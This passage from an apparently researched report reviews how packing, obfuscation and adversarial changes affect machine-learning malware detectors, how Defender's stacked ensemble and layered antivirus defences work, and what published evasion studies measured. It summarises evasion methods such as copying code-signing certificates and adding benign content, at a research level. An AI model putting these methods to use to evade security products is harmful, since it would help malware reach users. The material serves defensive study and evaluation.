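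The last row is probably the closest to the situation of a vendor that trains on copies it has packed with common tools. Malware authors often write their own packers, and the model missed about two-fifths of the packed malware from real attacks. Even its best false-positive rate in the table, 3.5%, is far too high for a product.

Strong encryption removed nearly all the useful evidence. The model still classified 72.7% of AES-Encrypter files correctly, but mainly because the harmless programs in the collection were larger, which affected the size and entropy of the encrypted files. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when those two features were removed and the remaining ones were chosen using a balanced set of encrypted files.

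A model trained on carefully balanced data was also vulnerable to added benign content. The researchers took 2,494 packed malicious files that the model had detected and added byte sequences and strings typical of harmless files. After an average of 34 additions per file, 2,483 evaded the model.

### Eight tools and five models

Gibert and colleagues repeated much of this work with newer files, and compared models that use feature lists, raw bytes or greyscale images of the file. Besides UPX, Hyperion, Themida and Enigma, they used the packer MPress, the loaders Amber and Nimcrypt2, and Mangle. Mangle replaces telltale strings with random characters and copies a code-signing certificate from another program, in this case Microsoft Word, but does not pack the file.

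The following results are for LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees that uses the EMBER features. Each pair gives the share of harmless files flagged, then the share of malware detected.

| Tool | No packed files in training | BODMAS's own packed files added | Copies from the same tool added | Copies from the other seven tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPX | 27% / 93% | 12% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 7% / 93% |
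| MPress | 13% / 99% | 6% / 98% | 1% / 99% | 6% / 97% |
| Themida | 19% / 99% | 12% / 99% | 1% / 99% | 5% / 98% |
| Enigma | 17% / 99% | 15% / 91% | 2% / 99% | 4% / 93% |
| Hyperion | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 0% / 1% | 76% / 99% |
| Amber | 75% / 91% | 56% / 99% | 3% / 90% | 49% / 99% |
| Nimcrypt2 | 45% / 67% | 69% / 83% | 0% / 0% | 28% / 46% |
| Mangle | 0% / 31% | 0% / 10% | 1% / 99% | 0% / 23% |

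For the first four tools, training on packed copies worked well, and it worked best when the copies came from the same tool and included equal numbers of malicious and harmless programs. The packed files already in BODMAS were less useful, even though the researchers added equal numbers of each kind. One likely reason is that the numbers were unequal within individual packers, such as UPX. A vendor can correct this imbalance by packing its own copies.

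Training on copies failed for Hyperion and Nimcrypt2. The model gave nearly every file from these tools the same verdict, which suggests that it had learned no features that separate malware from harmless software. This agrees with the AES-Encrypter result. For such tools, the vendor has to use evidence from the running program or accept that a static model will block either nearly all of their files or nearly none.

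Mangle's success came almost entirely from the copied certificate, since copying the certificate without changing any strings also reduced detection to 31%. A product that verifies signatures should detect that the copied signature doesn't match the file, but a model that only checks whether a certificate is present can't.

### Exposure and network size

*Measuring Malware Obfuscation* (Reglein, 2025), a study published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that training a neural network on obfuscated programs mattered more than the network's complexity. The study tested networks that classify images made from Windows programs, with obfuscation ranging from small structural changes to several layers of added material. Networks trained only on the original programs did much worse on obfuscated ones, while networks that had trained on a limited number of obfuscated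 examples held up better.

*Feature-level Malware Obfuscation in Deep Learning* (Dillon, 2020) reports a similar effect for Android apps. Adding features from harmless apps to malware raised the share missed from 3% to 55% for a network that used calls to Android functions as input. Training on such mixtures, with all three types of feature in the study, restored most of the lost detection, whereas doubling or halving the network's depth made no noticeable difference. But Dillon assumed that the malicious features stay visible, and packing hides them.

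Detection rates alone can overstate how much training on packed files helps. When Gibert and colleagues added BODMAS's packed files to the training data of ResNet, one of their image-based networks, its detection rate for UPX-packed malware rose from 85% to 94%, but the share of harmless UPX-packed files it flagged also rose from 30% to 42%. With balanced UPX-packed copies in the training data, it detected 95% of the malware and flagged 3% of the harmless files. Vendors therefore have to choose harmless training examples as carefully as malicious ones.

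### What balanced models rely on instead

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) examined what a model learns once packing no longer distinguishes malware from harmless files. They used Aghakhani and colleagues' original collection, kept all the malware packed, and raised the packed share of the harmless files from 0% to 100%. For each mixture, they trained a neural network, approximated it with a simple decision tree, and identified the tree's most important features.

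When the training set contained no packed harmless files, the most important feature was usually the string "QQSV", which is how a common sequence of processor instructions looks when read as text. The sequence occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked harmless files but in fewer than 400 of the 4,396 packed malicious ones, because packing hides the code. The model was using visible code as evidence that a program was harmless.

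As the share of packed harmless files rose, the model came to rely mainly on byte sequences from digital certificates, which were more common in harmless files, and it still did so when every file was packed. An ensemble of decision trees showed a similar pattern. Mohammed and Zhang judged that at most 10% to 15% of the important features reflected malicious behaviour.

A small tree may leave out some of what the original model uses, and the files date from 2017. Still, the result is consistent with Mangle's success, since a model that relies on certificates is easy to evade by copying a certificate. Balancing packers in the training data removes one misleading clue, but the model may come to rely on another.

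### Unpacking before extracting features

Unpacking addresses the cause of the problem because the features then come from the program itself. If a product recognises the packer, it can run the matching unpacker. *PackHero* (2025), which presents a method for identifying packers, suggests this approach. Matching unpackers are quick for common packers but don't help with a packer nobody has analysed. Generic unpackers let the program unpack itself, then copy the result from memory. They usually assume that all the original code is in memory at some point, but some protectors reveal only one fragment at a time. Other protectors stop running when they detect a debugger.

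An emulator can also unpack files, with fewer resources than a sandbox, according to *On the Effectiveness of Binary Emulation in Malware Classification* (2022). The vendor has to use the same unpacking in training and in the product. Otherwise, a model trained on the original code will receive features of the wrapper whenever the emulator on a customer's machine stops before it finishes unpacking a file.

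Unpacking a file once may not be enough to expose its code. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes a sample of GuLoader, malware that installs other malware. Unpacking the sample produced encrypted data and an installer script that decrypted more code as it ran. Unit 42 concludes that a model trained on the structure of PE files would not be effective against this sample because it offered few structural clues.

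### Sending packed files to behavioural analysis

Behavioural analysis can expose a program that no available tool can unpack, although malware can still stay idle in a sandbox. The vendor first has to recognise that the file is packed. The traditional check looks for code sections with an entropy above 7 bits per byte, out of a possible 8. But archives and self-extracting installers fall in the same range, according to *ViPER* (2026), a paper on a packing-aware malware detector. Attackers can also keep entropy low, as the Zeus malware did by inserting selected bytes.

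*Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) reports a better packing detector, a model that recognised 99% of programs packed with standard tools. Custom packers are harder to detect. Aghakhani and colleagues used a combination of tools that found no packing in 5,752 malicious files, but when they examined 20 of those files by hand, 18 contained unpacking code.

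If around half of harmless programs are packed, detonating every packed file would also be very slow and expensive. A vendor would probably have to exclude files with a known good reputation first and detonate only the remaining uncertain ones.

### What vendors have published

ESET, an antivirus vendor, describes a form of unpacking in LiveGuard Advanced, its cloud service for analysing suspicious files. ESET says that examining compressed or encrypted code without further processing "would only attempt to classify noise". The service therefore runs a static machine-learning analysis alongside a more dynamic one, which extracts the file's instructions and "DNA genes", ESET's term for descriptions of the file's features and behaviour. According to ESET, this reveals malicious traits in packed files even without executing them. The description suggests emulation, though ESET doesn't use the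 word there.

In an older test on ransomware from 2017, ESET reported that its Augur model recognised samples when they ran in the infected device's memory. A packed program has usually restored at least part of its code by then, so scanning memory can serve the same purpose as unpacking, though it leaves less time to stop the program.

SentinelOne recommends behavioural analysis because legitimate software is obfuscated too. Gen Digital has experimented with a language model that reads a packed file's disassembled code and writes a Python function to unpack it. The company calls this a proof of concept, so it isn't evidence of how its products work.

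Evidence on whether vendors train on packed variants is less direct. CrowdStrike generates variants using attacks that may include packers, but neither of the examples it describes is a packer. ReversingLabs makes random changes to feature lists, but these probably give little protection against packing, because packing alters imports, strings, sections and entropy together.

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed files to six engines on VirusTotal that their vendors described as static machine-learning detectors. The engines flagged 67% to 92% of the harmless files, depending on the engine and packer. They also flagged 69% to 86% of harmless files packed with AES-Encrypter, which the researchers had written themselves. A rule against a known packer can't explain that result, so the engines had probably learned to treat packing in general as a sign of malware.

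Gibert and colleagues (2024) tested eight such engines and got more varied results. Four of the six engines that returned verdicts on UPX-packed files flagged about 6% or less of the harmless ones, possibly because UPX is easy to unpack. But the engines flagged 41% to nearly 100% of harmless files packed with Themida, and 58% to 100% of those encrypted with Hyperion. Two engines had the opposite problem with Nimcrypt2, passing all the malware along with almost every harmless file.

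These tests probably overstate how many false alarms customers experience. A freshly packed copy of a harmless program has no reputation and no valid signature. A company that sells packed software can sign it, and the antivirus product may already have a record of it from other machines. A small company's new release, or a program that a business has written for its own use, has less of this protection.

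## Combining models so that no single one decides

A static model that scores every packed program as suspicious does less harm if its output doesn't decide the result alone. Large products run many models on the same file, and some combine them with a stacked ensemble, in which a further model takes the base models' outputs and produces the final score. An attacker who evades one base model may not change that score. Parikh and colleagues' 2018 Black Hat slides describe the stacked ensemble in Defender's cloud service in unusual detail for a vendor, although some of the figures are hard to interpret.

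### The base models

Stacking helps only if the base models make different mistakes. Microsoft therefore varied their features, training algorithms, training data and optimisation settings. Parikh and colleagues listed nine of the models:

| Input | Type of model | Features (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Windows programs | Tree ensemble | 10,000 |
| Researcher attributes | Boosted trees | 190,000 |
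| Behaviour | Boosted trees | 6 million |
| Similarity hashes | Random forest | 512 |
| Similarity hashes | Linear model | 10 million |
| Static, behavioural and contextual features | Linear model | 16 million |
| Researcher attributes and similarity hashes | Linear model | 12 million |
| Emulation | Neural network | 150,000 |
| Detonation | Neural network | 10 million |

Researcher attributes are properties Microsoft's experts have defined, such as the packer used on a file. Contextual features describe a file's surroundings, including the address it came from and the process that started it. Some models looked for malware, others looked for harmless files or unwanted software, and some handled only business customers or a single file type.

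Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) described around 30 cloud models, most of them updated daily. At least nine classified the Emotet file as malware. The service reached its decision by combining the models' outputs with ensembles, reputation rules and lists of allowed files. Almost any way of combining outputs works when nine models agree, but many files are less clear.

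### Boolean and probability stacking

Boolean stacking combines only the base models' yes-or-no outputs, while logistic stacking combines their probabilities. The difference matters most for files that several models score as slightly suspicious.

Take an invented ensemble with two base models, whose scores are p₁ and p₂:

final score = σ(−3.5 + 5p₁ + 5p₂),

where σ is the same function as in logistic regression. If the base models score a file at 0.52 and 0.64, the final score is

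σ(−3.5 + 2.6 + 3.2) = σ(2.3) = 0.91.

Now suppose each model passes on a 1 if its score is above 0.9 and a 0 otherwise. Both inputs are then 0, and the final score is σ(−3.5) = 0.03. Boolean stacking discards scores of 0.9 or below, even when together they would have raised the final score. But an attacker who lowers one model's score from 0.99 to 0.91 gains nothing, because that model still passes on a 1.

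Parikh and colleagues listed six candidate algorithms for the combining model, including logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network, but didn't say which one Microsoft chose. They also used a clustering algorithm, which doesn't depend on labels, to group similar files, and gave the combining model each file's distance from the centre of every group.

Many base models produce no score for a given file. A PDF model can't score a Windows program, for example, and a detonation model has nothing to score until a sandbox has run the file. Treating a missing score as 0 would confuse "unknown" with "clean". Microsoft kept such files in the training data and added a yes-or-no feature to mark each missing output. Parikh and colleagues also suggested features for combinations of inputs, so that the ensemble can learn what a low score from one model means when another has returned nothing.

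The pattern of missing verdicts can also be evidence. In one example, two base models scored a file at 0.01 and 0.07, which both count as clean, and all the others shown returned "unknown", yet the ensemble scored the file at 0.92, as malware. Parikh and colleagues don't explain the result, and the table on the slide leaves out some rows, so a model that isn't shown may have detected the file. If the missing verdicts raised the score, an attacker might try to influence which models return a verdict.

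### Two files that scored 0.91

One of the published cases concerns a small attack in central and western Canada. It reached most of its targets, 73% of them businesses, within five and a half hours. These are the scores on the slide:

| Model | Score | Microsoft's reading |
|---|---|---|
| PDF model | None | Unknown |
| Model for files other than Windows programs | None | Unknown |
| Cloud model 3 | 0.06 | Clean? |
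| Similarity hash 1 | 0.07 | Clean? |
| Similarity hash 2 | 0.08 | Clean? |
| Researcher attributes | 0.99 | Malware |
| Ensemble 1 | 0.27 | Slightly suspicious |
| Ensemble 2 | 0.84 | Suspicious |
| Ensemble 3 | 0.91 | Malware |

A majority vote of the base models would have let this file through, since only one of the four with a verdict, the researcher-attribute model, rated it as malware. Ensemble 3 had presumably learned to give that model more weight when the others produced scores like these. But the researcher-attribute model's score was 0.99, so it might have blocked the file without an ensemble. That depends on its threshold, which Parikh and colleagues don't give.

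Their other case, a JavaScript file, is better evidence for stacking. A similarity-hash model scored it at 0.06, the JavaScript model at 0.52 and the researcher-attribute model at 0.64. None of these scores was high, yet Ensemble 3 again reached 0.91.

Ensemble 1 scored both files at 0.27, far below the 90% Defender normally required to block a file. The slides don't show how the three ensembles differ, or whether one takes another's score as input. Still, stacking alone didn't guarantee detection, and combining much the same evidence differently could reverse the verdict.

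### Tests with faulty base models

Parikh and colleagues also tested the ensemble when some of its inputs were wrong. In one test, they compromised a single base model for a growing share of files. They concluded that the ensemble was robust to this at a false-positive rate of 1%, but published the result only as a chart.

Another test added base models that gave random outputs:

| Random models added | Malware detected | Harmless files flagged |
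|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.18% | 0.875% |
| 2 | 96.12% | 0.883% |
| 4 | 96.04% | 0.891% |
| 6 | 95.89% | 0.894% |
| 8 | 95.85% | 0.897% |
| 10 | 95.85% | 0.913% |

Parikh and colleagues called the loss from adding random models negligible. With ten of them, the ensemble missed about 9% more malware in relative terms and raised about 4% more false alarms, which is a small loss for so much noise. However, they apparently added the random models during training, so the ensemble could learn to ignore them. An attack is harder to handle because it makes a model that was reliable in training give wrong answers about particular files later.

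A third test came closer to this and flipped the ensemble's two most important feature values. Class Central's chapter listing for the recorded talk, *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, includes a scenario in which an attacker crafts samples to flip verdicts, which is probably this test. The result is again a chart, but this one has no written conclusion.

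The tests that report a false-positive rate used a rate near 1%, which is far too high for a product. At a stricter threshold, a small change in one input could cause more missed detections. None of the tests ran a modified program through all the base models to count how many it evaded.

### An attacker who knows every model

Microsoft's own researchers had tested ensembles under more demanding conditions, in a paper that Parikh and colleagues cited in their talk. In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017) assumed that the attacker knew every parameter and threshold of every model in the ensemble, the case they considered hardest to defend against.

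Researchers used logs of about 2.4 million files that Microsoft's antivirus engine had run in its emulator. They took 50,000 features from the logs, including text that appeared in memory after unpacking, calls to system functions with their parameters, and sequences of three calls. They trained neural networks on these features and combined the outputs of three or five networks by majority vote.

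The simulated attacker changed up to 20 features, one at a time. It could remove features that raised the score, add features that lowered it, or alternate between the two. It chose the features at random or by using the network's gradient. Removing malicious features was generally more effective than adding benign ones.

*Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models* (2019), the published version of the study, charts the results. The most successful attack's evasion rate was up to roughly 30% against single networks, at most about 12% against three networks, and at most about 10% against five. Voting also worked better than the study's other two defences, distillation and a penalty on large weights, without noticeably reducing accuracy on unmodified files. But it needs more computation, and single networks achieved most of the same improvement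 when they had three or four hidden layers instead of one, which kept the evasion rate to about 12% or less.

Stokes and colleagues changed lists of features rather than working programs. They assumed that a malware author could rewrite the code to avoid a telltale function call, which may be hard in practice, and that the malware wouldn't recognise the emulator and stay idle. A real attacker also wouldn't have to stop after 20 changes. In the published version, Stokes and colleagues conclude that even the ensemble only slows a gradient-guided attack.

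### Shared features

All the networks in that study used the same kind of features, so a change that fooled one was likely to affect the others. Suppose an attack fools each of three models 20% of the time and the majority decides. If the models fail independently, the attack fools at least two of them with a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

If the same files fool all three, the attack still succeeds 20% of the time and the vote adds nothing.

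Defender's base models are more varied than this, but they don't fail independently either. The real-time models all work from the client's description of a file, which includes its entropy, number of sections, similarity hashes and behaviour during emulation. Two of the nine models in the table use researcher attributes, and three use similarity hashes. Packing a file may change its entropy, sections and hashes together. An attacker who targets these shared features can lower several models' scores with one modification, and an ensemble that has learned to give more weight to agreement between its models would then misclassify the file with high confidence.

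Recent research suggests that varying the features matters more than varying the algorithm. *REPLICANT* (2026) found that attacks on malware detectors carried over better between models of different designs that used the same features than between models that used different features. The 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues chose helped even a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a file by its similarity to known files. Every malicious program in their test evaded this model when it used the EMBER features, but it detected 93.5% when it used the chosen ones.

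*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested ensembles for detecting network intrusions, which combined their base models either by voting or with a further model. The ensembles did well on ordinary data, but on attacks designed to carry over from other models, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on malicious and on harmless traffic) was 0.87, lower than that of some individual models. The study used network traffic rather than files, and the ensembles weren't a vendor's, but the same problem arises wherever base models share a weakness.

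Attackers can also use several models. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested attacks on Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. An attacker who trained several surrogate models with different designs and looked for changes that fooled all of them had more success than with one surrogate, though evasion still wasn't guaranteed. A vendor that varies its models makes the attacker's work harder, but the attacker can prepare by training varied surrogates.

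### The data leak

Parikh and colleagues warned that data leaks can make an ensemble look much better in testing than it is. A leak occurs when information about the correct answer gets into a model's inputs. For example, if a file was labeled according to whether Microsoft had already blocked it, and a feature recorded that block, the ensemble could predict the label from that feature alone. It would then have little basis for detecting new malware. Stacking is particularly prone to leaks because base models usually do better on files they have trained on than on new ones. The combining model should therefore train on scores for files that the base models haven't seen.

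Microsoft ran its ensemble on live data for 60 minutes, then removed features that correlated directly with the labels:

| | With known leaks | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detected | 703,140 (92.2%) | 625,324 (82.0%) |
| Malware missed | 59,131 | 136,947 |
| Harmless items flagged | 21,030 (0.26%) | 29,540 (0.37%) |

Without the leaks, the ensemble missed more than twice as much malware and raised 40% more false alarms. The 82.0% figure is the fairer estimate, though it accounts for only the leaks that Microsoft knew about.

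On a test set of files from a later period than the training data, the ensemble detected only 2,177 of 23,359 malicious items, or 9.3%, and about 87% of its alarms were false. In their slides, Parikh and colleagues don't explain why its detection rate was ten times as high on live data. Malware made up 1.1% of the test set and 8.7% of the live data, but this difference alone shouldn't change the detection rate. The ensembles or the labels may also have differed. Parikh and colleagues also don't explain how either result relates to the 96.18% in the test with random models.

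Overall accuracy hides the problem. It was 98.4% on the later test set because nearly all the items were harmless and the ensemble passed most of them. For the live data, the accuracy printed on the slides doesn't match the counts. The slides give 98.1% with the leaks and 96.7% without them, but the counts give 99.1% and 98.1%. A buyer offered an accuracy figure for an ensemble should ask for the counts behind it.

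### The ensemble's share of blocks

According to Microsoft's 2018 figures, the ensemble accounted for 12% of Defender's cloud blocks. A breakdown by file type, which appears to cover these blocks, lists 68% unsigned Windows programs, 11% shortcuts, 8% documents and macros, and smaller shares of many other types.

So the ensemble blocked files for customers, but the figure doesn't show how many of those files another model would have blocked anyway, how many were harmless, or how many came from attackers who had tried to evade a model. It also leaves out everything Defender blocked on the device.

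The other 88% of cloud blocks came from elsewhere in the service, which suggests that a single confident model or rule could often block a file without the ensemble. This helps detection, because an attacker has to get past every model and rule. It helps less with false positives, because the ensemble can't reverse a model's block on a harmless program.

Stacked ensembles were still part of Defender's documented design in 2025. Microsoft says they combine models for particular file types, models for particular features, and monotonic models, all working from the client's description of a file. Defender uses the ensemble's verdict to allow or block the file before it runs. In 2018, detonation was one of the ensemble's inputs, but the later documentation lists detonation and the neural networks that read whole files as separate engines. The documentation doesn't give the ensemble's detection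 rate or its share of blocks. Some of the text may be old, since it repeats Microsoft's 2019 figure of five billion threats a month.

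## Backing the models with signatures, emulation and behaviour monitoring

A stacked ensemble merges many scores into one verdict. Endpoint products also have separate layers, such as signatures, emulation and behaviour monitoring, each of which can block a program on its own. An attacker who gets a file past every static model still has to get it past these layers. They add protection only to the extent that they catch malware the models miss.

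### What each layer adds and when it acts

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concludes from public documentation by the vendors Kaspersky, Palo Alto Networks and VMRay that products reserve behavioural analysis for programs that blocklists, signatures and static models could not classify.

| Layer | What it uses that a static model lacks | When it acts | Possible damage by then |
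|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and reputation | Records of known malware and of files on other machines | Before the program runs | None here, but the malware has usually reached someone else first |
| Emulation | Code and data that the program unpacks in a short simulated run | Before the program runs | None |
| Cloud sandbox | Minutes of recorded behaviour | Before the program runs, if the device holds the file long enough | None if the device waits, otherwise whatever the program does before the verdict arrives |
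| Memory scanning | Unpacked code in the real machine's memory | Soon after the program starts | The program's first actions |
| Behaviour monitoring | Events on the real machine, and which program started which | While the program runs | Encrypted files, stolen passwords, changed settings |
| EDR with analysts | Connected events, often from several machines | After an alert | Spread to other machines |

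Later layers generally have better evidence, but the malware has had more time to do harm by then. Kaya and colleagues count any malicious program that reaches behaviour monitoring as an infection, because it is already running. The product can then stop it, quarantine or delete its files and alert someone. Whether that is soon enough depends on the malware. A cryptocurrency miner stopped after a minute has done almost no harm. Files that ransomware encrypts before the product recognises it are lost unless there is a backup. A program that steals passwords may send them off within seconds, after which no product can get them back.

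### What vendors say about relying on one model

On a page written around 2019, Sophos called it "unwise" for any security product to rely solely on machine learning, because attackers would then have only one obstacle to overcome. Its Intercept X product combines models with behavioural detection, rules written by experts, and specific protections against ransomware and exploits.

Sophos based its recommendation to use many layers partly on its own research. In February 2017, it built a tool that turned a known harmless file into a malicious one while most models continued to classify it as harmless. Sophos said the tool still deceived most models in endpoint products when it wrote the page. It withheld the method for fear of helping criminals, and it published no figures. Sophos also had a commercial reason for the recommendation, because it sells layered protection.

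CrowdStrike took a similar position in 2023 when it called static machine learning only one layer of its defence. Kaspersky stated its position most clearly in 2021, when it claimed that confusing one model is not enough to make its products misclassify malware. A Kaspersky brochure from 2025 describes Adaptive Anomaly Control, a tool introduced in 2018 and improved since. The tool combines rules against suspicious actions with behaviour analysis and adjusts to what users normally do. But the brochure doesn't say that a model should never decide alone, or report how much each method contributes.

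Sophos also says that its layers make "convictions independently", so that if one misses a threat, another can still stop it. This doesn't establish that the layers' mistakes are statistically independent, because layers that decide separately can still tend to miss the same files.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers catch 40%, 50% and 60% of malware, and a file gets through only if all three miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets through is

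0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%.

Together, three mediocre layers would stop 88% of malware.

Now suppose an attacker finds a change that defeats two of the layers. If only the best layer still works, 40% of the malware gets through, and if only the weakest does, 60% gets through, five times as much as before. Packing can defeat both signatures and a static model, since both examine the file as stored. Malware that recognises artificial environments and stays idle can similarly defeat both an emulator and a sandbox.

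Layers can also overlap without any attack. If all three catch the same easy malware, the two weaker ones add nothing and 40% gets through. If each catches what the others miss, they could stop everything. The three detection rates alone are therefore compatible with any miss rate from 0% to 40%. The correct calculation is

share missed = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A missed) × P(C misses | A and B missed),

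where the bar means "given that". To test the assumption of independence, a vendor has to measure each layer on the files that got past the earlier ones.

AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test allows a rough estimate of this kind. Microsoft's online scan missed 190 of 10,000 malicious files. When the testers ran those files, later checks stopped about 96% of them, leaving only about seven unblocked. The figure for Panda, the weakest product in the earlier table, was about 93%. These are good results, but the malware was already about a month old or older.

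Each added layer can also add false alarms. Three layers that each flag 1 harmless file in 100,000 could together flag up to 3 in 100,000. A vendor that adds layers may have to set each one to flag fewer files, and each will then miss more malware.

### Modified malware against four antivirus products in 2018

Outside researchers have tested how well commercial engines detect modified versions of known malware. The older tests are mainly of historical interest because all the products have since changed, but the results show which parts of a product a given modification can defeat.

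Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, compared two machine-learning models with four antivirus products, whose licences barred the researchers from naming them. One model looked for short byte sequences and the other was MalConv. The researchers trained both on about 2 million files. They excluded antivirus products that advertised machine learning as their main technology and turned off cloud features that might upload their files.

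The main test applied up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, such as renaming a section or adding an unused import. The changes weren't supposed to affect what the malware did. Another test used UPX to pack the files.

| Detector | Malware detected, unmodified | Harmless files flagged | Files that evaded after up to ten changes, out of 1,000 | Packed malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
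| Byte-sequence model | 98.7% | 7.9% | 3 | 95.0% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 9.3% | 20 | 92.2% |
| Product 1 | 99.5% | 5.7% | 783 | 60.8% |
| Product 2 | 64.9% | 0.6% | More than 215 | 56.5% |
| Product 3 | 80.5% | 1.5% | 130 | 57.6% |
| Product 4 | 91.9% | About 6% | 215 | 95.2% |

Product 1 detected nearly all the original malware but missed more than three-quarters of it after trivial changes. It had probably recognised many files by signatures that matched a small part of the file. A third test supports this. The researchers overwrote up to two kilobytes of each malicious file, in a place important to the byte-sequence model's classification. This hardly affected either model, even when the new bytes came from harmless files, but the antivirus products detected fewer of the files.

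The models' advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. Their thresholds were very low, so a modified file's score had to fall a long way to escape detection. With those thresholds, the models flagged 8% to 9% of harmless files, which is too many for a commercial product. After packing, they flagged 25% and 32% of harmless files, while the products' false alarms hardly changed. Product 4 detected malware as well as it had before packing, probably because it could unpack UPX files.

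None of the random changes should have affected a program's behaviour, so an emulator should have produced the same evidence before and after them. Fleshman and colleagues concluded that if the products ran programs at all during a scan, doing so helped little. But the researchers only scanned the files, so they didn't test whether behaviour monitoring would have stopped the malware once it ran.

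The last test favoured signatures. Fleshman and colleagues hid malicious code in 13,560 harmless programs, largely by reusing instructions those programs already contained. Product 4 detected 22% of the altered programs that it had not flagged before the change. Detection rates for the two models and the other three products rose by about 1 percentage point at most, and two of those products got slightly worse. The researchers suspected that product 4 had a detection written for the tool they had used. They then trained a byte-sequence model on examples, and it distinguished altered programs from unaltered ones with 97.6% accuracy. A model can therefore learn to detect such an attack, but the vendor first has to collect or create many examples, whereas an analyst may be able to write a signature much sooner.

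### Why vendors may tolerate static evasion

*MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a stronger attempt to evade static detection. Three members of the team worked at the antivirus vendor Avast. Their software recorded which changes and added content had worked on earlier files and tried those first on new ones. When a file evaded detection, the software removed every unnecessary change, which revealed what the detector had relied on.

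The attack evaded the EMBER model for 74% of files, MalConv for 98%, and the static engines of three leading antivirus products for 32% to 48%. In the 2018 test, by contrast, MalConv was much harder to evade than any product. Random changes seldom contain the content that lowers a model's score most, but software that learns from successful attempts can find and reuse it.

The products had weaknesses of a different kind. In a test with 1,000 malicious files, changing a single byte hid 33 from one product, 32 from another and 3 from the third. One product relied partly on a hash of the code section, and another partly on section names. Over 80% of the files that evaded one of the research models also evaded the other, but less than 7% evaded the commercial engines. Engines that combine models with signatures thus seem to make different mistakes from a model alone, as a layered design requires.

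Song and colleagues offered three possible reasons why vendors hadn't fixed such weaknesses. Simple features, such as file hashes and lists of harmless strings, give fast verdicts with few false positives, so replacing them could slow detection or raise false positives. Vendors may also concentrate on the malware criminals currently use, which may not resemble the researchers' files. Finally, the behavioural layer may stop the malware when it runs, in which case evading the static engine doesn't matter much.

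They tested the third explanation with 30 modified ransomware programs. Two of the products blocked the programs that had evaded their static engines. The remaining product's behavioural layer missed all 30, and the ransomware encrypted the test machine's files and displayed its demands. The same product detected all 30 when it had an internet connection.

The modifications weren't meant to change how the ransomware behaved, so the behavioural layer would probably have missed the original programs too, and offline customers had been depending on the static engine without knowing it. The test is small and covers only ransomware, which is relatively conspicuous when it runs, but it shows why the number of layers in a product is a poor guide to how well it protects. One product's behavioural layer contributed nothing against these 30 programs, and the cloud made up for it.

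### Random changes against learned ones

An attack that works better against one model can work less well against a whole antivirus engine. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023) trained an attack program to evade an ensemble of decision trees. They compared it with Song and colleagues' software and with a version that picked changes at random. Then they submitted the modified files to leading antivirus engines on VirusTotal.

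| How the attack chose its changes | Evaded the decision trees | Evaded MalConv | Evaded antivirus engines, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' software | 76.1% | 60.1% | 2.6% |
| Trained attack program | 53.8% | 11.4% | 2.31% |
| At random | 36.9% | 7.7% | 11.65% |

The trained program had learned to lower the decision trees' score, which was of little use against engines that also rely on signatures and other models. Random changes were more varied and presumably broke more of the signatures. The success rate of random changes ranged from 2.15% to 34.48%, depending on the engine. Song and colleagues' software averaged 2.6%, which is consistent with its 32% to 48% in 2020 because it had then attacked each product directly and adapted to its verdicts.

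A few of the evasive files may not have worked as malware, because Kozák and colleagues didn't check the finished files. Instead, they tested each type of change on 100 harmless programs in a sandbox. Most types preserved the behaviour of nearly all the programs, but adding an import preserved it in only 66.

### A measurement from 2026

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) provides newer evidence from a much larger test, in which researchers modified tens of thousands of malicious programs with five attack tools, one in two versions. They then submitted a subset to VirusTotal, which combined 70 engines at the time. Nearly all the modified files evaded the 2018 EMBER model. In the part of the collection sorted by malware family, 98.4% of the files it had originally detected got past it after modification.

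Most of the ten engines the researchers chose from AV-TEST's top-rated products resisted the attacks well, but some other VirusTotal engines missed many of the files. As in 2023, success against the EMBER model didn't carry over to the leading engines, and tools trained against other models generally did better. According to the paper, Anderson and colleagues' early attack had shown the same pattern. On one set of malware, their trained program cut the median number of engines that detected a file from 54 to 26 out of 65, but random changes cut it to 16.

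These results support layered engines, but they don't show which layer was responsible for the resistance to evasion. Better models may explain part of it. The newer EMBER2024 model, a single static model with no other layers, was much harder to evade than its 2018 predecessor. It also detected 97.6% of the original files in the family collection, compared with 42.1% for the older model.

An attacker who targets a commercial product directly may also do much better. MalwareTotal's developers, cited in the 2026 study, reported evasion rates of 92.6% and 98.5% against two commercial products. The study itself used a modified version of MalwareTotal, which had a free packer in place of the original commercial one and was trained against the EMBER models.

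The researchers didn't check whether their modified files still worked, and they published most of the engine results only as charts. They also warned that engines on VirusTotal may run with different settings from the products customers install, for example without behavioural analysis in the cloud. A VirusTotal result mostly describes the layers that act before a program runs. It may understate the protection a customer gets, and it can't show how much damage a program would do before a later layer stopped it.

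### Behavioural models outside the laboratory

Behavioural models have to be good at detecting any malware that static layers miss. Kaya and colleagues tested whether they are, using records of what programs did on customers' machines. An antivirus vendor had collected about a million of these records in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. They cover about 900 malicious programs and 25,000 harmless ones, all of which the vendor's earlier layers had failed to classify. For comparison, the researchers gathered records of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes.

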